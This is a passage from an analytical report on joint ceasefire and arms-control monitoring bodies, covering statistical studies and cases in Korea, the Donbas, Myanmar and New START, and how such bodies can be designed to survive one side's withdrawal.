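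Evidence on peacekeepers is stronger, though they are a different kind of monitor. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), Fortna studied where peacekeepers go after civil wars, then controlled for factors that might affect both their deployment and the difficulty of keeping peace. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, summarises her finding that UN missions cut the risk of peace breaking down by about half in the decade after the Cold War. Observers may not account for all of that effect, because peacekeeping missions also bring money, vehicles and international attention.

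### A closer look at written ceasefires

Most of this research covers the period after a war has ended, but many joint bodies have to work during one. Clayton and Sticher (2021), in *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, therefore studied written ceasefires signed during and after civil wars from 1990 to 2019. They classified 190 of them by content. A basic "cessation of hostilities" contains little more than a promise to stop shooting. A preliminary ceasefire adds ways to check compliance, such as monitoring. A definitive ceasefire also covers demobilising fighters and the political dispute behind the war.

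In the main analysis, a ceasefire counted as ended when battle deaths passed 25 or the parties started a new ceasefire. Of the 84 basic ceasefires, 75 ended during the study, compared with 72 of the 106 preliminary and definitive ones. These counts don't account for how long each ceasefire lasted or how violent the war was, so Clayton and Sticher also estimated the risk of a ceasefire ending at any given time, controlling for violence in the previous month and other factors.

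| Comparison | Difference in the risk of ending | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary with basic ceasefires | 52% lower | 0.01 or less |
| The same, leaving out ceasefires with a planned end date | 47% lower | 0.01 |
| The same, when only renewed violence counts as an end | 50% lower | 0.03 |
| Definitive with basic ceasefires | 71% lower | 0.01 or less |

*Percentages calculated from the coefficients in Sticher's appendix. A p-value is the chance of seeing at least this large a difference if none really existed.*

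The second row excludes ceasefires that were meant to last only for a holiday or a delivery of aid. ETH Board's *Why conflict parties cease fighting* notes, for example, that the Afghan civil war repeatedly paused for the end of Ramadan. Few people would set up a monitoring body for a three-day truce, so counting such truces as failures when they expire on schedule makes monitored ceasefires look better than they are. Excluding them barely changes the estimate.

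The size of the reduction in risk is still very uncertain. When Clayton and Sticher tested whether a few unusual cases were driving the result, the p-value for preliminary ceasefires rose to 0.02. Calculating back from that p-value gives a plausible range of about 10% to 75% for the true reduction.

They also looked at monitoring separately from the other provisions. Among ceasefires that were not definitive, monitoring went with a 56% lower risk of ending. Among definitive ones, however, the published coefficients imply a risk about 80% higher when the text included monitoring than when it did not. A monitored definitive ceasefire still had a much lower risk of ending than a basic one without monitoring.

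Sticher suggests that selection may explain why monitored definitive ceasefires appear to end sooner. The parties may write monitoring into the ceasefire itself in hard cases and leave it to the general committee that oversees the peace agreement in easier ones. If so, some ceasefires coded as unmonitored did have monitors. The estimate is also imprecise, and its plausible range includes the possibility that monitored definitive ceasefires last longer.

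Judging a ceasefire by its text can also date the start of monitoring too early. A study that counts provisions would treat the Congolese ceasefire as monitored from the day the parties signed the mechanism, although the first joint inspection began ten months later.

Findings about peacekeeping can depend on which agreements a researcher includes, so relying on one dataset is risky. In Clayton and Sticher's main model, the presence of peacekeepers made no detectable difference to how long a ceasefire lasted, though larger forces were associated with longer ceasefires. This doesn't directly contradict Fortna, because she studied peace after civil wars, while many of Clayton and Sticher's ceasefires took place during them.

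### What newer data have added

*Ceasefires in Civil Conflict* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) reports that until recently, most research on civil war ceasefires consisted of case studies and advice to mediators. The Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset, compiled by researchers in Zurich, Oslo and Uppsala, now covers 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil wars from 1989 to 2020. It includes informal and one-sided declarations that collections of written agreements miss.

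Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022) used the dataset in *Costs and Cover* and found that ceasefires are more likely when violence is intense and when a mediator is involved. They compared each pair of opponents only with the same pair at other times, so permanent differences between wars could not produce the result. The finding matters for monitoring because violence often falls after a peak anyway, and a monitoring team that arrives at that point may get credit for the decline.

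One way around this is to compare the same place immediately before and after a ceasefire starts. *Windows of peace* (2023), a working paper on economic recovery, did this and found that ceasefires had only limited overall effects on violence. The comparison keeps slow changes in the war from distorting the result, but it can't show what monitors add, since they often arrive weeks or months after the ceasefire is supposed to start.

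Timing creates another kind of selection. *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements* (2023) examined 50 agreements signed between 1989 and 2008. The parties signed 35 of them during the war, five as the fighting ceased and ten afterwards. If negotiators include joint monitoring mainly when a deal is already close, monitoring will appear to cause peace that would have come anyway.

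*Private goods for peace* (2025) studied whole peace agreements using matching, which compares agreements that are alike in other measured respects, and tested for selection bias. It found that peace lasted longer where agreements gave regions control over revenue or helped former fighters return to civilian work, while most promises of economic development made no difference. A comparable study of joint monitoring would have to match agreements on how badly the parties wanted peace, which is hard to measure.

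Comparing periods within one war can remove some of these differences, because the parties and the conflict are the same. During Sudan's north–south peace talks, the government and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement agreed on a ceasefire in 2002, but fighting broke out again in early 2003. They then added a verification and monitoring team, and Sticher reports that the strengthened ceasefire held until the peace agreement of 2005. But the two sides may have accepted monitors because the renewed fighting had nearly wrecked talks that both wanted to continue, and their wish to continue could have been enough to keep the ceasefire in place without monitors.

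### Confidence or policing?

These studies do not establish how monitoring helps, if it does. Buchanan and colleagues drew on four workshops in October 2020 with more than 200 mediators, donors, researchers, activists and members of warring parties. They concluded that monitoring is better at building confidence and channels of communication than at policing violations. A party that expects punishment may become defensive or withdraw its commitment.

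In Colombia, the government, the FARC and the UN worked side by side near the 26 camps where FARC fighters gathered, and often solved problems on the spot. The two Colombian parties decided by consensus, and the UN only coordinated. Decisions slowed as they moved up the chain of command. In Ukraine, by contrast, the parties had little commitment to the ceasefire and used the monitors' reports to accuse each other.

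Fortna's results are partly consistent with this. Joint commissions that settle disputes did well in her study of wars between states. She also told History News Network that modest peacekeeping missions are "surprisingly effective". She thought the recent emphasis on stronger enforcement mandates might be misplaced, because peacekeepers can help enemies signal their intentions and stop accidents from escalating.

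But the statistics don't support a general rule against penalties. Peace also lasted longer when third parties guaranteed it, and a guarantee works largely by making an attacker face worse consequences. Similar evidence came up at the workshops. Monitoring in South Sudan seemed to have done little to change the violence because even serious violations had no meaningful consequences. Participants said that information often has no effect unless it leads to political, economic or reputational consequences, which is consistent with the theory of incentives. The arguments for and against penalties are compatible if monitors keep the parties talking and someone else applies the pressure.

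The workshops also concluded that monitoring is needed most in volatile wars, where it is least likely to work. If so, it would probably work best in definitive ceasefires, whose parties have already settled much of their dispute, but Clayton and Sticher's estimates suggest the opposite. Because monitors may have been miscounted, these estimates are only weak evidence against the workshops' view.

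To test whether monitoring bodies work by policing or by building confidence, researchers would need to compare bodies that publish findings of violation with bodies that only help the parties talk, in wars of similar difficulty. Counting deaths alone cannot separate the two explanations, because either one, if successful, would produce a longer ceasefire. The workshops and the statistics are also not fully independent, because Clayton helped to write both the Conciliation Resources report and the study of written ceasefires.

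### What the numbers can say about equal seats

None of these studies estimates the effect of equal seats. They usually record whether an agreement provides for monitoring and sometimes who does it. A body with three officers from each side, a body with five from one and two from the other, and a team of foreign observers may all receive the same code. Even the term "joint commission" is imprecise, because such commissions often include third parties as well as the rivals.

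Also, only a fraction of the 2,202 ceasefires in the large dataset are useful cases. About 70% of ceasefires have no provision for monitoring or verification. If that share held across the dataset, about 660 would have one. Many of those come from the same wars, so they are not independent tests, and only some would have equal seats. A researcher would then have to separate the effect of equal seats from the effects of a neutral chair, a consensus rule and peacekeepers.

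Research on power-sharing offers only a distant comparison. Caplan describes work by Martin, who found that sharing out territory and giving each side a proportional place in the army produced more durable peace than pacts among leaders. Martin's finding about the army concerns proportional shares, whereas the monitoring bodies in this report give rival parties equal seats.

A separate selection problem makes it hard to tell whether equal seats help peace last. An army that has nearly won rarely offers its enemy half the seats, so equal seats are more likely after a stalemate. If both sides keep the ceasefire because neither expects to win a new war, equal seats will be associated with lasting peace even if they contribute nothing to it. If the stalemate leaves both sides hoping that one more offensive will succeed, equal seats will look less effective than they are. To isolate the effect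 of equal seats, researchers would need to compare wars with a similar military balance whose monitoring bodies differed only in how they divided the seats.

The case for equal seats therefore rests on other evidence: the models of opposed inspectors, the Peruvian polling stations, and the fact that some rivals would not have joined on any other terms. The last point could matter a great deal for how long agreements last, but a comparison of signed agreements will miss it because it excludes agreements that a party refused to sign.

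## Why does one side withdraw, and what happens then?

Equal seats may persuade a rival party to join a monitoring body, but they don't guarantee that it will stay. A party that walks out gives up its veto, and everyone can see that it left. It could often do as much damage by staying and blocking decisions, so a wish to avoid getting caught isn't enough to explain a walkout.

### Leaving, staying away and getting in the way

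| What the party does | What the body can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal exit: it announces that it is leaving and recalls its members | Nothing that needs both sides | Russia, from the joint centre in eastern Ukraine, 2017 |
| Suspended attendance: it remains a member but stops coming | Nothing that needs a quorum, until the party returns | Two armed groups in Myanmar, 2018 |
| Denial of access: it attends meetings but keeps inspectors out | Meet and talk, without shared evidence | North Korea, from 1967 |
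| Obstruction: it takes part and uses the rules to delay or block | Everything on paper and little in practice | Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors in Korea, 1953 |

A party that stays in a body but obstructs its work can disable it as thoroughly as one that withdraws. Suspension is easier to reverse than withdrawal, which may be why Russia chose it for the New START nuclear treaty and India chose it for the treaty that set up its Indus commission with Pakistan.

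One form of withdrawal often leads to another. North Korea refused joint investigations for 24 years before it stopped attending full meetings of its armistice commission, and it formally left three years after that. Comparing the years before and after the formal exit would not show the value of joint investigations, because they had ended 27 years earlier.

When fighting follows a walkout, the walkout may have caused it, or one side may already have decided to fight and left for that reason. Comparing the area with a similar one that the body never covered can help separate the two explanations. Suppose violations rise from 100 to 150 a month in a monitored district after army A leaves the body, and from 100 to 140 in the comparison district over the same period. The war was then getting worse anyway, and the withdrawal probably explains only about 10 of the extra 50 violations.

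### Korea and the disputed general

The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty. The armistice created a Military Armistice Commission of ten senior officers, with no chair. Five came from the United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, and five from North Korea's army and its Chinese allies. Their job was to supervise the armistice and settle violations by negotiation.

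Either side's senior officer could send a joint observer team into the demilitarised zone without the other side's permission, but the team needed officers from both sides. United Nations Command (1995) reported that the North had failed to join investigations of more than 170 serious incidents since April 1967. The Command is a party to the armistice, so its report is also an accusation against the other side. The two sides agreed on very few facts. By 1991 the Command had accused the North of about 430,000 violations, and the North had accused the Command of about 836,000.

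A second body, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, was supposed to check that neither side brought in extra troops or weapons. The Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The neutral commission could act only when equal numbers from each pair attended.

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) in Korea ran into trouble within months. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes inspectors in the North who had to announce their checks two hours ahead and could not see original documents. When the head of the Swedish delegation joined an inspection at a railway station on the Chinese border, he found many boxes of apples. In October 1953, the United Nations Command asked for a search of an airfield where it suspected that the North had smuggled in fighter planes. The Polish and Czechoslovak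 members delayed the team's departure. Once the team arrived, the base commander refused to show the log that might have shown how long the planes had been there, and the four countries could not agree on a report.

South Korea imposed similar restrictions on inspectors from April 1954. The United Nations Command cancelled the armistice's provisions on supervision in 1956 and its ban on new weapons in 1957. So both sides helped end the inspections, long before anyone left either commission.

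The dispute that broke up the Military Armistice Commission began on 25 March 1991, when the Command appointed a South Korean, Major General Hwang Won-tak, as its senior member and spokesman. The North refused to accept his credentials. It argued that South Korea had not signed the armistice, did not belong to the Command and could not speak for all the forces in the South. The Command replied that its commander had signed on behalf of South Korea's forces too, that South Korean officers had sat on the commission for decades, and that each side chose its own members without the other's approval.

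The Command had the better legal argument, because the armistice lets each side appoint its own five officers and does not mention nationality. But the North wanted a peace treaty with the United States that would remove American troops from the peninsula. Accepting a South Korean as the other side's spokesman would have weakened its claim that Washington was its real opponent. The Command had some warning, since the North had reacted badly when a South Korean officer raised the idea informally, and in January 1991 the neutral commission had written to both sides about the likely problems.

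Full meetings of the Military Armistice Commission stopped at once. The 459th, on 13 February 1991, was the last that both sides attended. The North also stopped reporting on the troops and weapons it brought in. In May 1992 South Korean soldiers killed three armed intruders inside the demilitarised zone, and the Command called a meeting about it, but the North sent nobody.

On 28 April 1994 North Korea announced that it was recalling its remaining members and staff. The next day the Command's guards counted about 80 North Korean soldiers in the shared area at Panmunjom, about 20 of them carrying automatic rifles. The armistice allows each side 35 soldiers there and forbids automatic rifles. China announced its own departure at the start of September, "taking into consideration the request of the Korean side" (quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*), and its delegation went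 home in December.

The neutral commission weakened at the same time. After Czechoslovakia split in January 1993, the North refused to accept the Czech Republic in its place and forced its delegation out in April. The North had already cut off water and electricity to the camp where the Czechoslovaks and Poles lived, and in November 1994 it told Poland that its membership was over. The Polish delegation left in 1995.

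The neutral commission never formally closed. Stars and Stripes' *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting* (2007) reported that the Swedish and Swiss generals still met every week. A Polish general joined them a few times a year, entering from the South Korean side. These meetings could not satisfy the armistice's rule on equal attendance, because two members came from one pair of countries and at most one from the other.

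North Korea did not abandon the rest of the armistice. United Nations Command (1994) reported that the North had promised in May to keep every provision unrelated to the Military Armistice Commission. The telephone line at Panmunjom stayed open, and colonels from the two sides kept meeting.

During the boycott, the North even joined a new body with equal seats. In August 1993, the North and the Command agreed to form a working group, with seven regular members from each side, to recover the remains of soldiers killed in the war. The North returned 145 sets of remains between November 1993 and September 1994. Through the working group, it had contact with American officers on a subject that didn't require anyone to admit a violation.

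In June 1998 the two sides began talks between generals, with four representatives each. Neither side fully gave way. The talks gave the North its direct access to an American general, but the Command's four representatives included a South Korean. South Koreans have also held the post of senior member on the old commission since 1991, according to USFK, the American military command in South Korea.

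The Command warned in 1995 that minor incidents could escalate without the commission, but it had also reported that the demilitarised zone was quiet in 1994, with no serious violations that its own forces could see. North Korean submarines intruded into the South's waters in 1996 and 1998, but the armed clashes of the late 1960s had been far bloodier, even though the commission was meeting regularly then. A working commission would probably have made little difference to the most dangerous crisis of the early 1990s, which was over North Korea's nuclear programme, because the armistice doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

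If the commission had been good at containing incidents, similar incidents should have taken longer to settle during the boycott. Three cases of American helicopters straying into the North allow a rough test. In December 1994, during the boycott, the North shot one down, killing one crewman, and released the other after 13 days, after an American diplomat had travelled to Pyongyang. In 1969, when the commission was fully operating, the North held three crewmen for more than three months. In 1977, also before the boycott, it returned a survivor within days. Three cases are too few to settle the question, but they give no sign that the boycott made such incidents harder to resolve.

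In Korea, joint monitoring had mostly collapsed before the withdrawal. Arms inspections had ended in the 1950s and joint investigations in 1967. The withdrawal did end the regular formal meetings, but the two sides restored most of their usefulness through meetings between colonels, telephone calls and, eventually, talks between generals. The two armies' ability to destroy each other explains the absence of war much better than either commission does.

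### The joint centre in the Donbas

In 2014, war broke out in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, between Ukraine and armed groups that Russia supported. That September, Ukraine and Russia set up a Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination. Each country supplied one of its two heads and a staff of officers. The officers from both sides worked in the same headquarters, which was in Soledar from 2015.

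Russia denied being a party to the war, but its officers held seats on the joint monitoring body alongside Ukraine's. The armed groups that called themselves the Donetsk and Luhansk "people's republics" had no seats.

The centre did its most practical work on water, gas and electricity. Pipes and power lines crossed the front, so repair crews needed both sides to stop shooting. Officers at the centre obtained promises for a "window of silence", a local truce of a few hours or days, according to *SMM facilitation and monitoring of infrastructure repair in eastern Ukraine* (2018), by the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). OSCE monitors then watched the repairs, often from both sides of the front at once.

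Each side feared that the other would use the pause to move troops, so the officers agreed on which company would do the repair, when it would work, and sometimes how many people and vehicles it could bring. Even while the centre was fully staffed, distrust delayed repairs.

Russia and Ukraine gave different reasons for Russia's withdrawal from the JCCC. UNIAN's *Russia to withdraw its officers from JCCC* (2017) reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, accused Ukraine on 7 December 2017 of trying to stop the centre's work. A week later Ukrainian officers showed the monitors a Russian letter announcing the departure. The Russian foreign ministry blamed new Ukrainian rules that, from January 2018, would require Russians to give electronic notice of a visit, according to Vchasno's *Russia Decided to Withdraw its Representatives from the Joint Center* (2017).

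Ukrainian minister Vadym Chernysh gave another explanation in Interfax-Ukraine's *By withdrawing from JCCC, Russia trying to force Ukraine into dialogue*. He said Russia wanted to make Ukraine deal directly with the armed groups and had been complaining about the centre's format since the summer.

The entry rules may have been a real problem for the officers, but they hadn't taken effect, and an exemption could have solved it. Chernysh's account better fits what happened to the empty offices. Ukrinform's *OSCE confirms withdrawal of Russian officers from JCCC* reported that when the monitors rang two of the centre's numbers on 18 December, after the Russians had left, members of the Donetsk republic's "ministry of emergency situations" answered.

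The next day the OSCE watched 75 Russian officers leave Ukraine. In Dokuchaievsk its monitors found a member of the Donetsk republic in the Russians' old office, writing in the same logbook. In Horlivka four men in military-style clothes without insignia drove up in the Russians' old vehicle and introduced themselves as the centre's "new representatives". Ukraine did not accept the armed groups as a replacement for Russia.

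The withdrawal immediately ended the direct link between Russian and Ukrainian officers in the war zone. *Withdrawal syndrome*, published by the Ukrainian media centre UCMC, called this link a unique channel between the two militaries. The British Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *FCO statement on the Joint Centre for Control and Coordination in Ukraine* credited the centre with numerous local ceasefires and predicted that the withdrawal would also cause trouble for the OSCE monitors.

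But repairs continued because the monitors took over much of the liaison. They dealt with the Ukrainian officers who had stayed in Soledar and, separately, with the armed groups. From January 2017 to August 2018, the monitors watched about 1,450 windows of silence for 150 repair projects. The published total includes about eight months after the withdrawal but does not list them separately.

Some repairs in 2018 were slow. That spring, leaks twice cut off or sharply reduced the water the Petrivske pumping station sent across the front. Restoring the supply took about two months the first time and two weeks the second. In April, gunfire injured five employees on their way to the Donetsk Filtration Station. Their company evacuated the plant for five days, which left nearly 380,000 people short of water. To keep the plant running, the monitors then sent almost 515 patrols over nearly 130 days.

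Not all of this can be blamed on the Russians' withdrawal, because fighting had also cut off water near the same plant in early 2017, before they left the centre. But the monitoring mission reported that the withdrawal was still making it harder to clear mines, restore ceasefires and move around safely, and it wanted the centre restored to its original form. A fair test would compare how long repair crews waited for promises of safety before and after December 2017, for similar breaks on equally dangerous stretches of the front.

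The monitors counted about 980 explosions in the Donetsk region in the reporting period in which the Russians left the country, up from 650 in the previous period. In the Luhansk region the count rose from about 240 to 950. According to TASS's *Kiev uses withdrawal of Russian monitors as pretext to shell Donbass*, Russia's envoy claimed that Ukraine had used the withdrawal as a pretext for more shelling. But the monitors found craters in towns held by the armed groups and wounded civilians from a town held by Ukraine, all from the evening of 18 December, so both sides had probably been firing heavily.

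A jump over two days can't show whether the withdrawal caused the shelling. The longer record suggests that the centre had restrained the fighting very little. According to Mackiewicz, the monitors reported more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017, nearly all of them before the Russian officers left. They recorded roughly 300,000 the following year. The number should have risen if the centre had been doing much to restrain the fighting.

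The ceasefire had failed long before Russia withdrew, but the withdrawal damaged the arrangements for local truces. The monitors could only partly replace these arrangements because they had no authority over the combatants. The arrangements survived in some form because towns on both sides relied on the same water pipes. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 ended the monitoring mission as well.

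### Myanmar's committee under an army chair

In October 2015 Myanmar's government and eight ethnic armed groups signed the Nationwide Ceasefire Agreement. Several of the largest armed groups refused to sign, so the ceasefire was not in fact nationwide. The signatories set up a Joint Monitoring Committee with ten members from the government, ten from the armed groups and six civilians, three chosen by each side.

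PA-X, a database of peace agreements, lists the *Joint Monitoring Committee Guideline for Each Level (Draft)* (2015) as agreed, despite the word "draft". Under its terms, a decision needed a majority within each of the three groups, so neither side could outvote the other. A regular meeting also needed at least seven members from each side, so any four of the ten armed-group members could stop one by staying away.

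The chair always came from the government side. DVB, a Burmese news outlet, reported in November 2015 that a serving officer, Lieutenant-General Yar Pyae, would lead the national committee. A retired brigadier general became one of the two vice-chairs, apparently in the post meant for a civilian. The army's divisional commander chaired the committee in each state, and another army representative chaired each local committee.

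If soldiers take rice from a village, the villagers' complaint might go to a state committee whose chairman commands those soldiers. A team can investigate only with a committee's permission, and all its members must sign the report, so one member can hold up the report by refusing. If the committee confirms a violation, it writes to the violator's organisation, which decides on any punishment under its own rules. A complaint that the national committee can't resolve goes to another joint meeting of the same parties.

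The armed groups also had to follow these rules when their own fighters broke the ceasefire. But the government's army was far stronger, and it claimed the right to move through the whole country as the national army. The ceasefire had not produced an agreed map of who controlled which territory. Armed groups complained that the army dominated the committee and used the ceasefire to enter areas it had been unable to take by fighting.

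These complaints reached a crisis point in 2018. In March the army sent troops into an area held by the Karen National Union, one of the two strongest signatories, to rebuild a road. The army said the road was for development, but the Karen considered it a military supply route. Fighting drove about 2,000 villagers from their homes, and the committee had no power to order either force out.

That October, army leaders met the signatories and pressed them to promise never to secede. At the end of the month, the Karen National Union, one of the two strongest signatories, suspended its participation in the formal peace talks. Soon afterwards the other, the Restoration Council of Shan State, stopped attending the monitoring committee.

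The committee's national work stalled, but contacts between local commanders continued. Neither group renounced the ceasefire, and formal talks resumed in early 2020. There were clashes in the meantime, including more over the road, but neither group returned to full-scale war. The ceasefire could evidently survive a year without a functioning committee.

On 1 February 2021 the army overthrew the elected government. Later that month the ten groups that had by then signed the ceasefire suspended negotiations with the new rulers, and foreign donors suspended support for the peace process. By the end of March Karen fighters had captured an army outpost and the air force was bombing Karen villages. The army maintained that the ceasefire was still in force, and some of the smaller signatories kept meeting its negotiators, now led by Yar Pyae, but the joint committee no longer did any real monitoring.

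The war that followed the coup displaced more than three million people. Some of the worst fighting broke out in Sagaing, in the centre-north, where new resistance groups formed after the coup and the committee had never monitored a ceasefire. The committee's collapse can't explain the war, because the coup destroyed the committee and started the fighting at about the same time. A committee with better rules would probably have collapsed too.

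The question is harder to answer in Karen areas, because a ceasefire had been working there. Records of when each army prepared its attacks would help. If commanders were already moving troops and stockpiling shells before the committee stopped meeting, its end was a symptom of the return to war. Joint monitoring had probably been restraining the fighting if local ceasefires lasted longer in districts where officers from both sides still met after the coup.

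### Why a veto was not enough

Parties with equal numbers of seats may still disagree about who the sides are. A veto can block a finding, but it is useless as a protest about who the other side is. If North Korea had kept attending with General Hwang as the Command's spokesman, it would have been treating South Korea as a full party to the armistice, even if it rejected everything he proposed. If Chernysh was right, Russia had a similar problem, because while its officers shared the centre with Ukraine's, Ukraine could treat Russia as its opponent and avoid dealing with the armed groups.

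Myanmar's armed groups had accepted their opponent, but their veto was of little use because it could block decisions without preventing a road from being built. Zimbabwe's opposition was in a similar position, with many seats on its joint committee while the president kept control of the police. A group that complained got little in return and might expose its witnesses, so it had little to lose by staying away. The groups then used suspension like a strike, withholding cooperation to get better terms while remaining free to return.

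A party planning an attack can get rid of witnesses by removing the other side's officers. But if it wants surprise, it has a good reason to keep attending, because people often suspect that a walkout means an attack is coming. In February 2015, armed groups in the Donbas captured Debaltseve, the town where the joint centre had its headquarters, just after a new ceasefire was supposed to begin. Russia stayed in the centre for almost three more years. Even the fear of a walkout can encourage cheating, as in the earlier ceasefire calculation.

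A change of government can wreck a balanced body without any change in its seats. Poland and Czechoslovakia, the North's two nominees, had held two of the four seats on Korea's neutral commission since 1953, but the North no longer trusted either to be neutral after their communist governments fell in 1989. China left the armistice commission when the North asked, even though it had opened diplomatic relations with South Korea in 1992. In Myanmar, the armed groups had signed a ceasefire with a government that was at least partly civilian, but after the coup they faced only the army.

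## Can a monitoring body be designed to outlast a withdrawal?

Negotiators can prepare for most withdrawals when they draft an agreement, although no voting rule could have saved Myanmar's committee from something as drastic as the coup. They first have to decide whether it matters most that the body keeps working after one side leaves, that each side can still learn what the other is doing, or that both keep their promises. Achieving one does not guarantee the others. In Korea, for example, the neutral commission went on meeting for decades after its inspections had ended.

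### Preparing for an empty chair

Suppose armies A and B have a joint body with three members each, and A is thinking of leaving.

If party A wants to leave the body, a notice period obliges it to announce its departure some months ahead. This gives party B time to find other ways of watching A, and mediators time to change A's mind. But B has to keep its promises during those months, knowing that A is about to drop its own. If B expects an attack when the notice runs out, it may decide to strike first. A can also avoid giving notice by remaining a member and not turning up.

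A quorum rule can keep the body working after one side withdraws. For instance, a side that misses two meetings in a row might stop counting towards the quorum. The body can then act without the absent side, but that side loses the veto that persuaded it to join, and a finding made by the other side's officers alone looks like one more accusation from a rival. A safer version lets the remaining members receive reports, keep records and refer complaints to an outsider, but not make findings.

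A permanent secretariat with its own funds can keep the files, trained staff and telephone lines in place after one side withdraws. If both sides pay two years' costs in advance, that side can't close the office during those years by withholding its share. The money may be hard to justify in quiet years, and the staff still can't enter that side's bases without permission.

Even after a walkout, B can also collect information that needs no cooperation, such as satellite pictures or readings from a river gauge on its own side of the border, though the richer side can usually collect more.

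Arbitration can continue after a party withdraws if an outsider can fill that party's empty seats. The 1947 peace treaties gave no outsider that power. An award made in a party's absence records what the agreement required, but the absent party will probably call it illegitimate, and an adverse ruling may make it harder for that party to return. Courts could enforce arbitration awards under the Bangladesh Accord, but armies rarely face that kind of enforcement.

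Under graduated suspension, if A refuses an inspection, B withholds something similar and leaves the rest of the agreement in place. Both can then resume cooperation one step at a time. But this also lets A stop the part it dislikes and keep the parts it wants, and each countermeasure leaves both sides with less information.

A monitoring body's rules can make a penalty take effect after a complaint unless the body votes to stop it. The accused party then gains nothing by causing a deadlock or staying away. But a false complaint triggers the penalty just as a true one does, so the rules need to limit who can complain and how often.

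### New START after the inspections stopped

New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 1,550 warheads by the treaty's counting rules. It also limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

The treaty also created a Bilateral Consultative Commission, in which the two countries met as equals. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, either country could call a session and raise any compliance question. They had to meet at least twice a year unless they agreed otherwise. The work was confidential, and each country paid its own costs. The two delegations made decisions by agreement, such as the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), on equipment for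 playing back data from missile tests.

The commission depended entirely on both countries' willingness to attend. Unresolved disputes also favoured the accused country, which had to discuss any claim that its new weapon fell under the treaty but could deploy the weapon in the meantime.

The treaty was much stronger on information. Twice a year, each country declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. It reported within five days when it took a missile out of its launcher, and gave 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory so that the other country could watch by satellite.

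Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year to check these figures, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage sites and former bases. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, then the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The head of the inspection team and a member of the host's escort both signed the report. The inspectors could record anything they found unclear, and the hosts could add an explanation.

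Inspecting even ten missiles makes cheating risky. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles, and American inspectors chose ten at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* reports that the commission last met in October 2021, and that in August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, in protest at American support for Ukraine. Russia gave formal notice on 28 February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Vladimir Putin said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms control talks. He later said Russia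 would keep to the treaty's main limits.

The treaty allowed either country to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. By suspending the treaty instead, Russia avoided the notice period and stopped sending data the same day. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but its inspectors still could not enter Russian bases. It also asked for an emergency session of the commission in March 2023, and Russia refused.

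The United States responded in stages. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how it withheld its data update in March 2023 and most of its notifications from June, while still treating the limits as binding. This left Russia room to resume full compliance, but Russia did not do so. It had already got what it wanted, which was to end inspections while keeping the limits in place.

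Each side then had to rely on satellites and other national technical means instead of inspectors. With these, it can count the other's silos, submarines and bombers and would probably detect a large build-up, but it can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that Western analysts think Russia's main land-based missile, the Yars, can carry up to six warheads but usually carried three or four under the treaty.

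The State Department's conclusions about 2024 show how much the United States could still determine. The department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. But it judged that Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department couldn't certify compliance, though it did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security. It also admitted that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. This is one party's assessment of the other, and its more detailed evidence is classified.

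New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep the treaty's limits informally for another year. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. Days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did.

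Since then, no binding agreement has limited either country's long-range nuclear weapons. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* notes that a few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remain in force, but they don't restrict arsenals. According to the newsletter *Life after New START*, the United States ignored the Russian offer mainly because American experts had come to agree that their country needed a larger arsenal, partly in response to China. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement set out no steps towards limits.

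The main limits held, at least roughly, for three years after Russia's suspension, but the treaty may deserve little credit for that. The Insider argues that Moscow never found the ceilings a real constraint. *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), likewise argues that the treaty never hindered Russia's weapons programme. Downs and colleagues made the same objection to easy promises. But Russia did give something up by staying within the limits, since the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that it could add hundreds of warheads to missiles it has already deployed. It may plausibly have held back for fear that the United States would do the same, and that fear doesn't depend on a commission.

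Some of the information lost when New START expired came from the American government's own reporting. While the treaty was in force, the government had to certify every year that its satellites could monitor Russian compliance, and to warn the Senate of any sign that Russia planned to break out of the limits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* proposes writing such duties into ordinary law. A legislature can do this without the rival's consent, and the duties would then outlast the next treaty.

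### The Indus arbitration without India

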